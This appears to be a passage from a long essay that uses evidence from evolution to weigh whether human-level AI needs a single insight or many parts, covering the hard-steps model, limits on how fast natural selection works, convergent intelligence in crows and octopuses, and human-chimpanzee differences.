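In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015), an anthropologist who helped found evolutionary psychology, describes what the parts might be. He says evolution packed the brain with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". His "iron law" is that a program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes its owner stupid about others. For example, a program for reading facial expressions relies on facts about faces that don't help judge where a thrown stone will land. He concludes that a mind grows more capable by adding different programs, and that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover.

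The iron law holds for all conceivable problems taken together, since any assumption that helps with some of them must hurt with others. But people face problems from only one world, where causes come before their effects and nearby things tend to be alike. A single learning method that exploits such regularities could do well at nearly everything people care about. Tooby himself says that brains never had to solve every possible problem, and human-level AI doesn't have to either.

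The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a different person from Fred Brooks, based his argument on how long different abilities took to evolve or develop. About 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years of life on Earth passed before the first fish, whereas farming, writing and expert knowledge all appeared within the last 20,000 years or so. He concluded that reasoning and language are fairly simple to add once an animal can move around in a changing world and sense enough of it to survive. In his view, perception and movement are the hard part because they took most of evolutionary history to develop. Someone who agrees could think that perception and movement require many pieces and still expect a single insight to supply reasoning. But most of the 3 billion years before fish came before any animal had a nervous system, so they are weak evidence about how hard perception is.

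### What the time went on

The dates in the argument are solid enough, but we can't tell from them how much of evolution's trial and error involved brains. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Nearly all of them were single cells without a nervous system. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive today, and before farming there were fewer than 10 million people. Trials of brains were therefore a tiny fraction of the total, though still far more than any laboratory could run.

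Natural selection also favoured greater intelligence only when its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Shulman and Bostrom add that more intelligent animals may take longer to mature, and that in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Much natural selection also acted on other traits, as in the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. Tomasik concedes that most selection over the 20 million years before humans favoured traits other than intelligence. If greater intelligence seldom gave animals a net advantage, its late arrival is poor evidence that it is complicated.

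Defenders can reply that even a small part of the time would have been enough for a simple improvement to arise and spread. Suppose that changing a single base pair makes an animal cleverer and gives it 1 percent more offspring, and that this change arises in one of every 100 million copies of the DNA. Each newborn has two copies, so in a population with a million births per generation the change appears about once in 50 generations. Most new variants, even useful ones, die out by chance, and this one has about a 2 percent chance of spreading. The average wait is then 50 × 50, or 2,500 generations, which is 25,000 years for an animal that breeds at the age of ten. If intelligence brought a net benefit for only one percent of 500 million years, that is still 5 million years, or 200 times the average wait.

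This reply is good for changes that help immediately and on their own. It is weaker for changes that help only in a brain that is already large, because then only the time since large brains appeared is relevant. For example, a simple learning method could have evolved late if it is no better than instinct in a brain of a few thousand neurons but much better in one of a few billion.

### Simple designs that selection can't reach

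Natural selection keeps a variant only if it helps its bearers now, or at least does them little harm, whereas an engineer can spend months on a machine that doesn't work yet because she expects it to work eventually. A population can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better.

Suppose that the benefit requires two particular changes and that either one alone is harmful. By the earlier calculation, both would arise together in a single newborn about once in 2.5 billion generations, or 25 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. The real wait would be somewhat shorter because harmful variants can linger for a few generations, and much shorter if the first change were harmless and could spread by luck. An improvement can therefore be nearly impossible to evolve even if it is simple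 to describe and a programmer could easily make both changes at once.

The wheel is the usual example. People have used wheels for about 5,500 years, but no animal has ever evolved wheels to roll on, although some bacteria swim by turning a filament with a rotary motor. In a large animal, a living wheel would have to turn freely on its axle, and blood vessels and nerves crossing the gap would twist and break. It's also hard to see how a half-formed wheel would help an animal. So 500 million years without wheeled animals is no evidence that a wheel has many parts. The example isn't perfect, because wheels are of little use without fairly smooth ground. Evolution may have failed to produce them because they wouldn't have helped, rather than because it couldn't reach them.

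Powered flight doesn't have that problem, since it was clearly useful. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it separately, probably through stages in which a partial wing helped them jump, glide or keep warm. Defenders of the long-time argument can take this as a sign that evolution repeatedly finds useful abilities when a gradual path exists. But vertebrates had lived on land for more than 100 million years before any of them flew, and that wait is a poor measure of how many ideas it takes to build an aeroplane. Birds and bats use the same wings for lift and thrust. Cayley's plan separated the two, and the machines that followed it were much easier to build than a mechanical bird.

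Defenders have a stronger reply when it comes to brains. Tomasik argues that a system which needs all its components in place at once is hard to evolve, so human intelligence probably developed gradually. If a gradual path existed, evolution wasn't stuck, and the length of the path is some evidence of how much there was to build. Also, if supporters of the silver bullet hypothesis say that evolution couldn't reach the simple design, they can no longer cite the human brain as proof that the design exists, because the brain doesn't contain it.

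They can avoid this difficulty by saying that evolution did find the simple change early. For example, the essential idea might be a way for neurons to adjust their connections through experience, which very old and simple animals already had. Evolution would then have taken hundreds of millions of years to adapt it to different bodies and make it energy-efficient enough for larger brains. The long-time argument depends on the assumption that a sufficient idea would have produced human-level intelligence soon after it appeared. That doesn't follow if the idea also needs a lot of hardware, which an animal has to eat enough to sustain. This seems to be the most serious gap in the argument, because it remains even if the argument's defenders are right about the dates, the usefulness of intelligence and the power of natural selection.

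### What engineers can leave out

Even if evolution assembled intelligence from many parts, some of those parts have nothing to do with thinking. As Shulman and Bostrom note, engineers can run computers on electricity, so they don't have to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. They also don't have to design an immune system, or a brain that can grow from a single cell and keep working at every stage.

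Engineers have other advantages over natural selection. They can copy a component from one machine into another, whereas evolution can't copy a useful neural circuit from an octopus into a crow. They can also plan several changes together, or discard a bad design and start again. In the human eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In the octopus eye, the fibres run behind these cells, so there is no blind spot. Vertebrates have kept the worse arrangement for some 500 million years, although a camera designer could have corrected a similar flaw quickly.

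Tooby also weakens the inference from brains to machines, although he believes that intelligence has many parts. He says that evolution has explored only "a tiny and special subset" of all possible programs and that others would work on different principles. If so, the brain's tricks are one way to be intelligent, and engineers may need a different set, which could be smaller or larger.

The best defence is that engineers can only leave out a part if they know they don't need it. Nobody has a list that separates the parts of the brain that produce intelligence from those that keep an animal alive. Some parts also seem necessary in any mind that combines many programs. Tooby recalls climbing halfway up a cliff in the Sierra Nevada, where the sight of the drop terrified him but he still had to reach safety. Engineers building a mind with separate programs for fear and for planning a route would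 also have to design rules about which one takes priority, and a common format in which they can exchange information.

Engineers also can't avoid the problem by rerunning evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a billion years of nervous systems in a single year. They assumed 10 to the power 25 neurons alive at any time, about a tenth of them in insects. The simulation would need between 10 to the power 31 and 10 to the power 44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10 to the power 16, and another century of computer progress at the usual rate wouldn't have closed the gap. A better-designed search would need less computation, since it could select for intelligence alone and drop mutations that always kill. But they couldn't tell whether this would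 reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

So the defenders are right that engineers need a great deal of guidance that blind search can't provide without huge amounts of computation. But engineers don't need a separate insight for each part of the brain. A learning program can acquire many of its parts from data, as Turing hoped, and data about the human world already contain much of the information that evolution and culture have accumulated.

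### Luck that every observer would find

Other writers draw a more hopeful conclusion from evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that if a blind process produced intelligence, human engineers should be able to do it too, just as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. Shulman and Bostrom identify a flaw in this reasoning that also affects the argument from the brain's long evolution.

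The mere fact that humans evolved can't show that intelligence is easy to evolve. In one possible world, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce intelligent beings. In another, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1,000 planets with life succeeds. In both worlds, the inhabitants of a successful planet would look back on an evolutionary history that ended in intelligence, while failed planets would have nobody to notice the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because certain facts have to be true before anyone can observe anything.

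The extent of the bias depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose a fair coin toss determines how many people will exist: ten if it lands heads, a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find that you exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist, and heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities that contain more observers, so tails becomes a hundred times as likely as heads.

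Under the self-indication assumption, someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should end up thinking the world where intelligence evolves easily is about 10 to the power 1,000 times as likely as the other. That ratio overwhelms any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to such a strong conclusion from almost no data. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, one has to look for evidence that observers wouldn't find automatically. Shulman and Bostrom discuss two kinds: when the important steps happened, and whether intelligence also evolved outside our own line of ancestors.

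The long-time argument is that intelligence took a long time to evolve because a lot had to evolve first. That inference is unreliable if intelligence arose on Earth by luck, because a single very improbable mutation could account for the whole delay. An engineer might be able to write down the idea behind that mutation in a paragraph.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter modeled how such luck would affect the dates. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, roughly halfway through the sun's 10-billion-year lifetime. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, he reasoned, people should find themselves on a younger planet. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched the lifetime of a star, since the two have no obvious connection. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that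 observers exist only on the few planets where it evolved unusually early.

In this model, evolution has to pass through several hard steps in a fixed order. Carter's later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), calls a step hard if it is "against the odds within the allowed time". Once one hard step is complete, the next has a small chance of happening each year, and that chance stays the same from year to year. The model leaves out the time taken by all the other steps, which are easy.

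Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years and evolution there needs two hard steps, each of which would take 100 billion years on average. The chance that both happen in time is about 1 in 800. On the planets that succeed, the steps come on average after 1.7 and 3.3 billion years, evenly spaced through the habitable period. If the second step were ten times as hard, taking a trillion years on average, successful planets would be ten times rarer, at about 1 in 8,000, but the average dates on those planets would hardly change. So their inhabitants could not tell from fossil dates how hard either step had been.

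*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) explains that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, because a cell usually needs several rare mutations before it becomes cancerous. With *n* hard steps, the chance of having completed them all by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. Cancer data confirm a power law of this kind, and researchers sometimes use it to infer how many mutations a cancer needs.

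For life on Earth, the model estimates how many hard steps there were but not how difficult they were. Watson (2025) states in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* that, on average, the last of *n* steps comes after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period. Carter's original figure of 10 billion years for this period fits one step. Later research suggests that the brightening sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion years, which puts humans about four-fifths of the way through the period and fits four steps.

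Much larger numbers of hard steps fit the timing badly. If four-fifths of the period has gone, the chance that a successful planet would have finished seven hard steps this early is 0.8 to the power 7, or 21 percent. For a hundred steps it is about 2 in 10 billion. The same reasoning limits how many hard steps are likely to have occurred in the evolution of brains. Suppose there were five hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans. The other four should be scattered at random over the 4.5 billion years before that, and nervous systems have existed for only about an eighth of this time. The chance that two or more of the four occurred after nervous systems appeared is then about 9 percent.

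The model therefore counts against a version of the many-pieces view in which evolution needed dozens of lucky breakthroughs to build the brain. It doesn't count against the more common version, in which there are many pieces but each is fairly easy to evolve. Watson lists this as one alternative to hard steps, with a large number of innovations that each take time and lead predictably to the next. A hundred such innovations at 5 million years apiece would take 500 million years, but one improbable innovation on a lucky planet might take just as long. We have only one planet to examine, so we can't tell from the total time which of these happened.

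### The 2025 reassessment

There may also have been no hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) examines five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Researchers usually regard these steps as improbable because each seems to have happened only once, but the paper gives two other explanations for this. A step may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out without a recognisable trace. Or the first lineage to succeed may have taken over the available habitats and prevented others from following. Both could apply to humans, since several related species with large brains lived until fairly recently and our ancestors may have helped to drive them to extinction.

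Mills and colleagues also explain, without appealing to luck, why humans evolved so late. Geologists can name several things that could have delayed intelligence even if it was easy to evolve, though Carter had found it hard to think of any. The clearest is oxygen. People need a little over half of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and an open fire needs nearly 90 percent of it. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so the air has suited humans for roughly the last 9 percent of the Earth's history. On this account, each step came fairly soon after the environment allowed it. Mills and colleagues offer this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have disproved that model.

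If they are right, evolution took so long partly because oxygen was low, and not only because better brains were hard to evolve. Low oxygen helps explain the first few billion years, but it explains much less of the brain's own history. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, and low oxygen can account for at most the first third of that time. The long-time argument can still be based on the other 400 million years. Watson makes a similar point in defence of the hard-steps model. He sees no basic reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, so he counts the combination of traits that sets humans apart as an unlikely step.

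Watson accepts that slow environmental changes matter and adds them to the model. If the Earth needed about 1.5 billion years in total to adjust after the earlier steps, the best fit drops from four hard steps to two or three, including the evolution of humans. The two theories also make different predictions about other planets. Astronomers should almost never find oxygen-rich air produced by life there if photosynthesis that releases oxygen was a lucky accident, but such air should be common wherever life has had enough time if there are no hard steps.

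Carter's first list had only two hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and a "final breakthrough in cerebral development". An improbable step need not be simple, so even this breakthrough may not have been a silver bullet. A step might be unlikely because it required one strange mutation or because it required a dozen ordinary traits to come together in one species, and either would count as a single step in the model.

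### Crows, octopuses and other separate cases

Observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, but they may not find it in other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore better evidence than human evolution about how easily intelligence evolves.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Some octopuses use tools and solve problems. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a captive crow who bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. They also mention elephants, whose abilities some researchers compare to those of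 great apes.

Some of the shared abilities are specific. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes memory experiments with cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus. The animals learn that the same signal means different things depending on where or under what conditions they meet it. After a delay they face identical signals, so they can choose correctly only by recalling the situation in which they learned each meaning. Cuttlefish do this without a hippocampus, the structure that mammals rely on for memories of particular events.

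Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, also pose a problem for the view that intelligence is rare because of its disadvantages. According to *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, a 2026 study, most of them live short and largely solitary lives. They have little time to benefit from what they learn and few companions to learn from, yet they evolved flexible behaviour. This supports the defenders' claim that intelligence, up to a point, was useful in many circumstances.

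The separate cases make it unlikely that the path from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain depended on an extraordinary accident. They are weaker evidence of how many parts such a brain contains. Evolution could have assembled many easy parts several times, or enlarged the same simple learning mechanism several times, starting from something the common ancestor already had. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but as Shulman and Bostrom point out, all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes, inherited from a shared ancestor. Likewise, an equally important ingredient of intelligence might have evolved only once, with a great deal of luck, before the lineages separated.

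Convergent evolution weakens the claim that engineers must reproduce the parts of the human brain. Birds have no layered cortex like ours. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, perform about as well as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams. It lists four convergently evolved features that may be necessary for complex thought in birds: many neurons that combine information from different sources, a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine, and activity that can hold information in mind for a short time. Four is far fewer than Minsky's thousands of subsystems, but each item describes a whole system, and an engineer with only the list would still have to work out how to build each one.

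Some biologists doubt that these animals share a general ability. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) questions whether the mammalian cortex, its counterpart in birds and the vertical lobe of the octopus should be treated as general-purpose computers that differ mainly in capacity. If thinking depends closely on an animal's senses and body, a crow and an ape may pass the same test using different specialised skills. That would fit Tooby's idea of intelligence as a collection of tricks better than the idea that it has a common core.

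Several separate lineages have evolved from simple nervous systems to tool-making animals, but only our own branch of the apes is known to have gone further, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom warn against reading much into this, because the first species to reach that level may prevent any others from following. It is also possible that whatever produces a crow's intelligence would not work at a larger scale, just as a chess program can beat every human player and still be useless for anything else.

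## The short time since humans and chimpanzees split

The short-time argument, the main reply to the long-time argument, starts from the fact that our ancestors still lacked human-level intelligence only 7 million years ago. Natural selection works slowly, so it can't have built many complicated mental abilities since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Yet people can do things that selection never prepared them for. Our distant ancestors gained no reproductive advantage from solving equations, and writing is only about 230 generations old. So whatever our line gained must be both small and general, and someone who understood it might be able to describe it briefly.

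In *Behold the Talking Chimp*, the psychologist Gary Marcus describes the puzzle that our line took only about six million years to develop speech. He adds that language, and whatever else separates us from chimpanzees, comes from changes to at most 1.5 percent of the letters in our DNA. The genome has about 3 billion letters, so that is up to 45 million letters. Copying errors alone, without selection, would have changed about 9 million letters in each line over this period, and most of those changes probably do nothing. The percentage is therefore less useful than an estimate of how many of the differences selection could have produced.

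Yudkowsky used comparisons with chimpanzees to argue against Hanson in 2011, and he developed the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In his account, a human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex (the part behind the forehead) and no doubt many small adjustments. He thinks this needs explaining, because selection on brains probably became much stronger once our ancestors competed mainly by their wits, so we might expect a largely new organ. He thinks a few hundred thousand generations were too few for one to evolve.

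Yudkowsky also considers what we would see if each improvement in intelligence had been harder to evolve than the last. The leading species would have slowed down and others would have caught up, so several species might now have a simple language. Poison follows this pattern, since many species are poisonous and none has poison so much better than its rivals' that it has taken over. But no other species is close to us in intelligence, and brain size in our line grew at a steady or slightly rising rate. Yudkowsky accepts that stronger selection could explain the rise. The lack of competitors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the first highly intelligent species may have held others back, as Shulman and Bostrom warned.

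### How much selection can change in 300,000 generations

At 22 years a generation, 6.5 million years is roughly 300,000 generations. The simplest way to estimate the most that selection could do in that time is to count bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If each pair of animals has four young and two live to breed, selection has kept half of them, which is one bit. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a pair with 16 young, of whom two survive, which is one in eight, or 3 bits.

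He took one bit per generation as about right for mammals. The limit applies to the whole population, not to each animal. At that rate, 300,000 generations would allow 300,000 bits, or about 37 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 6,000-word essay in plain text. The date of the split makes little difference. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* gives a range of five to eight million years, which would allow 28 to 45 kilobytes.

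The idea behind the limit goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He derived the rate from how much reproduction a population loses while a better variant replaces a worse one. His standard rate is about 0.29 bits per generation, which would give the human line 11 kilobytes of genetic information since the split.

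In 1957, the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated how quickly a species can replace one gene variant with another. For a new variant to take over, the animals without it have to die or fail to breed. Haldane calculated that these losses typically total about 30 times the size of the population, and that the total depends little on how useful the variant is. If a species can survive losing a tenth of its members this way in each generation, one replacement takes about 300 generations. According to the essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, part of Haldane's reasoning was that breeders find it difficult to select for every quality they want at the same time. At his rate, the human line has had time for about 1,000 replacements since it split from chimpanzees. If each one changed a single letter of DNA, listing the positions and new letters would take about 4 kilobytes.

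Robert Worden applied this reasoning to brains in his 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, estimating that the designs of human and chimpanzee brains differ by at most about 5 kilobytes. He was measuring information in the animal rather than in its DNA. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, while all members of another have blue, the second species has one more bit of design for eye color. In a postscript to the paper, Worden (2022) restates the limit as about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation, where *n* is the average number of offspring per pair. All of an animal's traits share this limit, including its immune system and limbs. Five kilobytes over 300,000 generations is about one bit of brain design every seven or eight generations.

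A different calculation gives similar sizes. Smith (2006), in *Information content of human intelligence and life*, used the proteins in human cells to estimate that the instructions separating a human intelligence from an unintelligent animal take up 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on the model. He proposed four times those figures as a safe upper limit.

### How recombination loosens the limit

Yudkowsky also used the one-bit limit in 2007 to calculate that the human genome could hold at most 25 megabytes of meaningful information, but a small simulation he wrote to check this didn't match his result. His mistake, which he explains in *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, seems to have been assuming that one death removes one harmful mutation. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so some animals inherit many more harmful mutations than others, and when one of them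 dies, all of its mutations are removed together.

David MacKay, a British physicist, had published a model with the same feature in 1999. Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites, each with a good and a bad version, and an animal's fitness is its number of good ones. If the versions start out at random, animals have 5,000 good ones on average and typically differ from that by about 50. When the worse half of the young die, the survivors average about 5,040. They mate at random, and their offspring inherit new mixtures of versions, so the offspring vary nearly as much as the previous generation did. The next round of selection can therefore add nearly as much again.

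After about 250 generations, every animal has the good version at all 10,000 sites. The population has gained 10,000 bits, an average of 40 per generation, although only half of the young died in each generation. Without this reshuffling of the parents' genes, called recombination, the gain is at most about one bit per generation, because good variants that arise in different animals can't come together in one descendant.

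In MacKay's model, the gain per generation grows with the square root of the number of sites. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain is roughly 10,000 bits per generation, and selection would perfect the whole genome in about 25,000 generations. That is less than a tenth of the time since the split, so if the model is realistic, the short time hardly limits how much selection could have changed the genome.

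Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They compare the populations that selection tends to produce with those that chance alone would produce. If rerunning evolution under the same conditions would always produce the same DNA letter, selection has supplied two bits, since there are four possible letters, but it has supplied none if the letter would be random each time. The most information that selection can add in a generation is *k* × *N* × *C*, where *N* is the population size, *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents, and *C* measures how unequally individuals reproduce.

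With *N* = 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, or about 22 megabytes since the split. This limit is much looser than the early ones because it accounts for variants spreading or disappearing by chance, which happens often, especially in a small population. Selection that forces a variant to take over immediately gains only one bit per unit of *C*, whereas selection that slightly improves the variant's odds can gain up to *N* bits.

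Hledík and colleagues also simulated populations of 40 individuals with 1,000 sites. Selection was so weak that it maintained less than a tenth of a bit per site, but the sites together held 88 bits, which required only about 0.0012 in *C*. They don't think evolution ever stayed near their limit for a million generations. Some selection was probably strong, and changing conditions may have reversed some of the gains.

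Kimura himself later reached a looser limit in *Limitations of Darwinian Selection in a Finite Population* (Kimura, 1995). He calculated that fewer than −(*N*/2) ln(1 − *L*) favourable variants can spread at the same time, where *N* is the population size and *L* is roughly the share of its reproduction that the species loses to this selection. For a population of 10,000 and an *L* of one half, the limit is about 3,500 variants.

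| Basis of the limit | Most that 300,000 generations allow |
|---|---|
| Haldane, one replacement per 300 generations | 1,000 replacements, or about 4 kilobytes |
| Worden, for the brain alone | About 5 kilobytes |
| Kimura's standard rate from 1961 | About 11 kilobytes |
| One bit per generation | About 37 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, with *N* = 10,000 and *C* = 0.03 | About 22 megabytes |
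| MacKay, if every variant helps independently | The entire genome |

### Tuning and new machinery

These limits differ so much mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how selection acts and whether useful changes depend on one another. MacKay assumes that fitness is a simple sum, which Worden calls absurd. In a chain of chemical reactions every enzyme has to work, and in a brain each type of cell has to connect to the right other types. Worden compares fitness to a product, in which a single zero makes the whole result zero.

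Multiplying the advantages isn't itself the difficulty, since two advantages of 1 percent come to 2.01 percent when multiplied and 2 percent when added. Hledík and colleagues also multiplied the advantages in their simulation. But Worden is right about parts that are useless without each other. Recombination can even do harm there, because it breaks up combinations that work.

So the answer probably depends on the kind of change. Complex traits are influenced by many variants with small effects, and selection can change such a trait quickly by making each helpful variant slightly more common. Our ancestors' brains could have grown and changed proportions this way, with far more than 5 kilobytes of genetic change. This process would probably not work as well for a new circuit whose parts all depend on one another.

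For that kind of machinery, Yudkowsky's point about order is a better guide than a count of bits. If variant B helps only animals that already have A, selection can't favour B until A is common, and it can't favour a variant C that needs both until B is common too. He calculates that a variant with a 3 percent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. At that speed, 300,000 generations allow about 340 steps in a row. With a 1 percent advantage and a population of 10,000, each step takes about 1,800 generations, so there is time for about 160. In his view, complicated organs consist mostly of old parts that every member of the species shares, with a "surface froth" of recent improvements that don't depend on one another.

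Those totals are too high because they leave out the wait for each variant to arise. In a population of 10,000, a particular change to one DNA letter appears about once in 5,000 generations. With the same 2 percent chance of spreading, one that goes on to spread appears about once in 250,000 generations. Our ancestors therefore can't have depended on many changes that specific. They must mostly have benefited from improvements that mutations in many different places could produce. Enlarging an existing part of the brain is a plausible example.

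Some evidence also suggests that brains are difficult to change. The evolutionary biologist Chung-I Wu and his colleagues found that the evolution of genes active in the human brain had slowed down, contrary to some earlier reports, according to Scientific American. This may be because changing one part of a complex organ is likely to disturb others. But a few important changes could still have occurred even if the average rate was slow.

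A weaker form of the short-time argument therefore still holds. Selection may have made a very large number of adjustments to our ancestors' brains, but it probably didn't have time to build many new mechanisms with long chains of dependent parts.

### How many ideas fit into a few kilobytes

Even the strictest limits don't show that our line gained only one idea. In an example from Worden, an innovation needs 40 bits of new design. It might be a new sense organ, such as a fish's detector for electric fields, or a new way of escaping predators. Five kilobytes is 40,000 bits, enough for a thousand innovations of that size.

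Five kilobytes is also about two pages of text. Two pages of corrections to a long book might change its central argument or fix a hundred unrelated misprints, and we can't tell which from their length. Conversely, a large amount of genetic change needn't correspond to many insights. If a thousand genetic variants each enlarge the cortex slightly, specifying them takes many bits, but an engineer could replace them all with one instruction to make the cortex bigger.

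A small genetic change can also have a large effect by turning existing instructions on or off. Worden describes a species of mole that has lost its eyes because a single gene switches off their development. If the rest of the instructions for eyes survive in its DNA, its descendants could regain them within a few generations. He presents this as a case where evolution can briefly exceed his speed limit. It also shows that a small genetic change does not necessarily reflect a simple insight, because an engineer who understood the mutation would still not know how to build an eye.

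Biologists have long suspected that changes to genetic switches were important in human evolution. In 1975, Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson tried to explain why humans and chimpanzees have such similar molecules but such different bodies and behaviour. They proposed that a fairly small number of changes had affected the systems that control when and where genes act (Preuss, 2013, in *Human Brain Evolution*). If they were right, much of what makes humans different came from using existing genes in new ways.

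Worden argues against a theory that would fit the silver bullet hypothesis very well. In 2014 Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues proposed that language arose in a single rapid event less than 200,000 years ago. They thought the essential change was a relatively minor one that gave people "merge", an operation that joins two expressions into a larger one and can apply again to its own results. Worden supposes that merge needed 24 bits of new brain design. In a population of about 10,000 people, or roughly 2¹³, the chance that one of them had the right design by luck was then 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. He says it would be remarkable if something so important needed fewer bits.

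This is not a strong refutation. One in 2,000 is the chance in a single generation, and 200,000 years is about 9,000 generations. If each generation brought a fresh set of random designs, somebody would probably have had the right one. "Remarkably little" is also what a supporter of the silver bullet hypothesis would expect. Worden's reasoning does count against a sudden event that required much more than 24 bits, since each additional bit halves the chance. He thinks language developed over as long as two million years, mostly by reusing abilities that earlier primates already had.

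The short-time argument also gives too little reason to think that a small change produced a general ability. Selection didn't prepare our ancestors for mathematics, so mathematical ability must be a by-product, but it could be a by-product of several abilities, such as language, spatial imagination and the patience to follow a procedure. People also learn most of their mathematics from others, so some of their ability comes from culture rather than from any change in the brain.

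Finally, the argument uses living chimpanzees as a stand-in for the common ancestor, although chimpanzees have been evolving for just as long as humans. Preuss says that King and Wilson assumed most of the differences had arisen in the human line. But if chimpanzees lost some abilities that the ancestor had, those abilities could have taken much longer than 7 million years to evolve, and the short time since the split would not limit how complicated they are.

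It is possible that the common ancestor had human-level abilities and chimpanzees lost them, but this would take several coincidences. Gorillas and orangutans, whose lines branched off earlier, don't have these abilities either, so they would probably have had to disappear three times. Fossils are also evidence against a large loss, because most of the brain growth in the human line happened within the last 3 million years.

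### The whole brain and the last step

The long-time and short-time arguments are compatible, because the first is about the whole brain and the second is only about what changed after humans and chimpanzees split. Worden's estimates fit both. Animals have had complex brains for more than 500 million years, he notes, or about 100 million generations. If selection added a tenth of a bit of information to the brain's design in each generation, the total could have reached 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Five kilobytes is 0.4 percent of that. Worden puts the human addition at no more than a few percent, and concludes that the growth of the human brain mostly provided more circuits rather than different ones. Both of his size estimates are upper limits, so neither shows how much information a brain needs.

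Description length makes the relation clearer. Let *K*(ape) be the length of the shortest description of an ape's brain, and let *K*(human | ape) be the length of the shortest program that turns this description into one of a human brain. Then:

*K*(human) ≤ *K*(ape) + *K*(human | ape) + a small constant

The long-time argument is about *K*(ape), while the short-time argument is about *K*(human | ape), which can be a few kilobytes no matter how large *K*(ape) is. So the short-time argument supports the claim that one insight could be the last missing piece, but not that one insight would be enough on its own.

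Yudkowsky argues that the last step should also be relatively quick for engineers. He imagines them taking 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, a large-brained human relative that had appeared by about 1.8 million years ago, and would be astonished if reaching human level took another 90. He reasons that evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to humans, and that engineers who had built such a brain would already have built a cortex, a cerebellum and a system for recognising objects. He compares chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to the icing on it.

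This argument assumes that engineers and evolution find the same steps hard. Yudkowsky thinks that nearly every step should be easier for engineers because they can plan ahead, but he admits that some could be much easier and others only slightly. In that case, engineers might reach the level of *Homo erectus* quickly and then slow down. He considers this unlikely unless somebody has specific evidence for it.

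He also argues that the last step happened too quickly to have depended on extraordinary luck. If five of Carter's hard steps occurred in 5.6 billion years, one would follow another within 7 million years less than 1 percent of the time. So if apes were the result of a hard step, the change from apes to humans probably wasn't another. But an unlikely combination of traits could have started to come together long before there were apes, so Watson can still count the evolution of humans as a hard step.

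Which argument is more relevant to AI depends on whether existing systems already have an equivalent of the ape brain. If they do, a fairly small addition might be enough, as it was for our ancestors. If they don't, most of the remaining work corresponds to the part that took evolution hundreds of millions of years, and knowing what makes humans different from apes would be of little use to an engineer.

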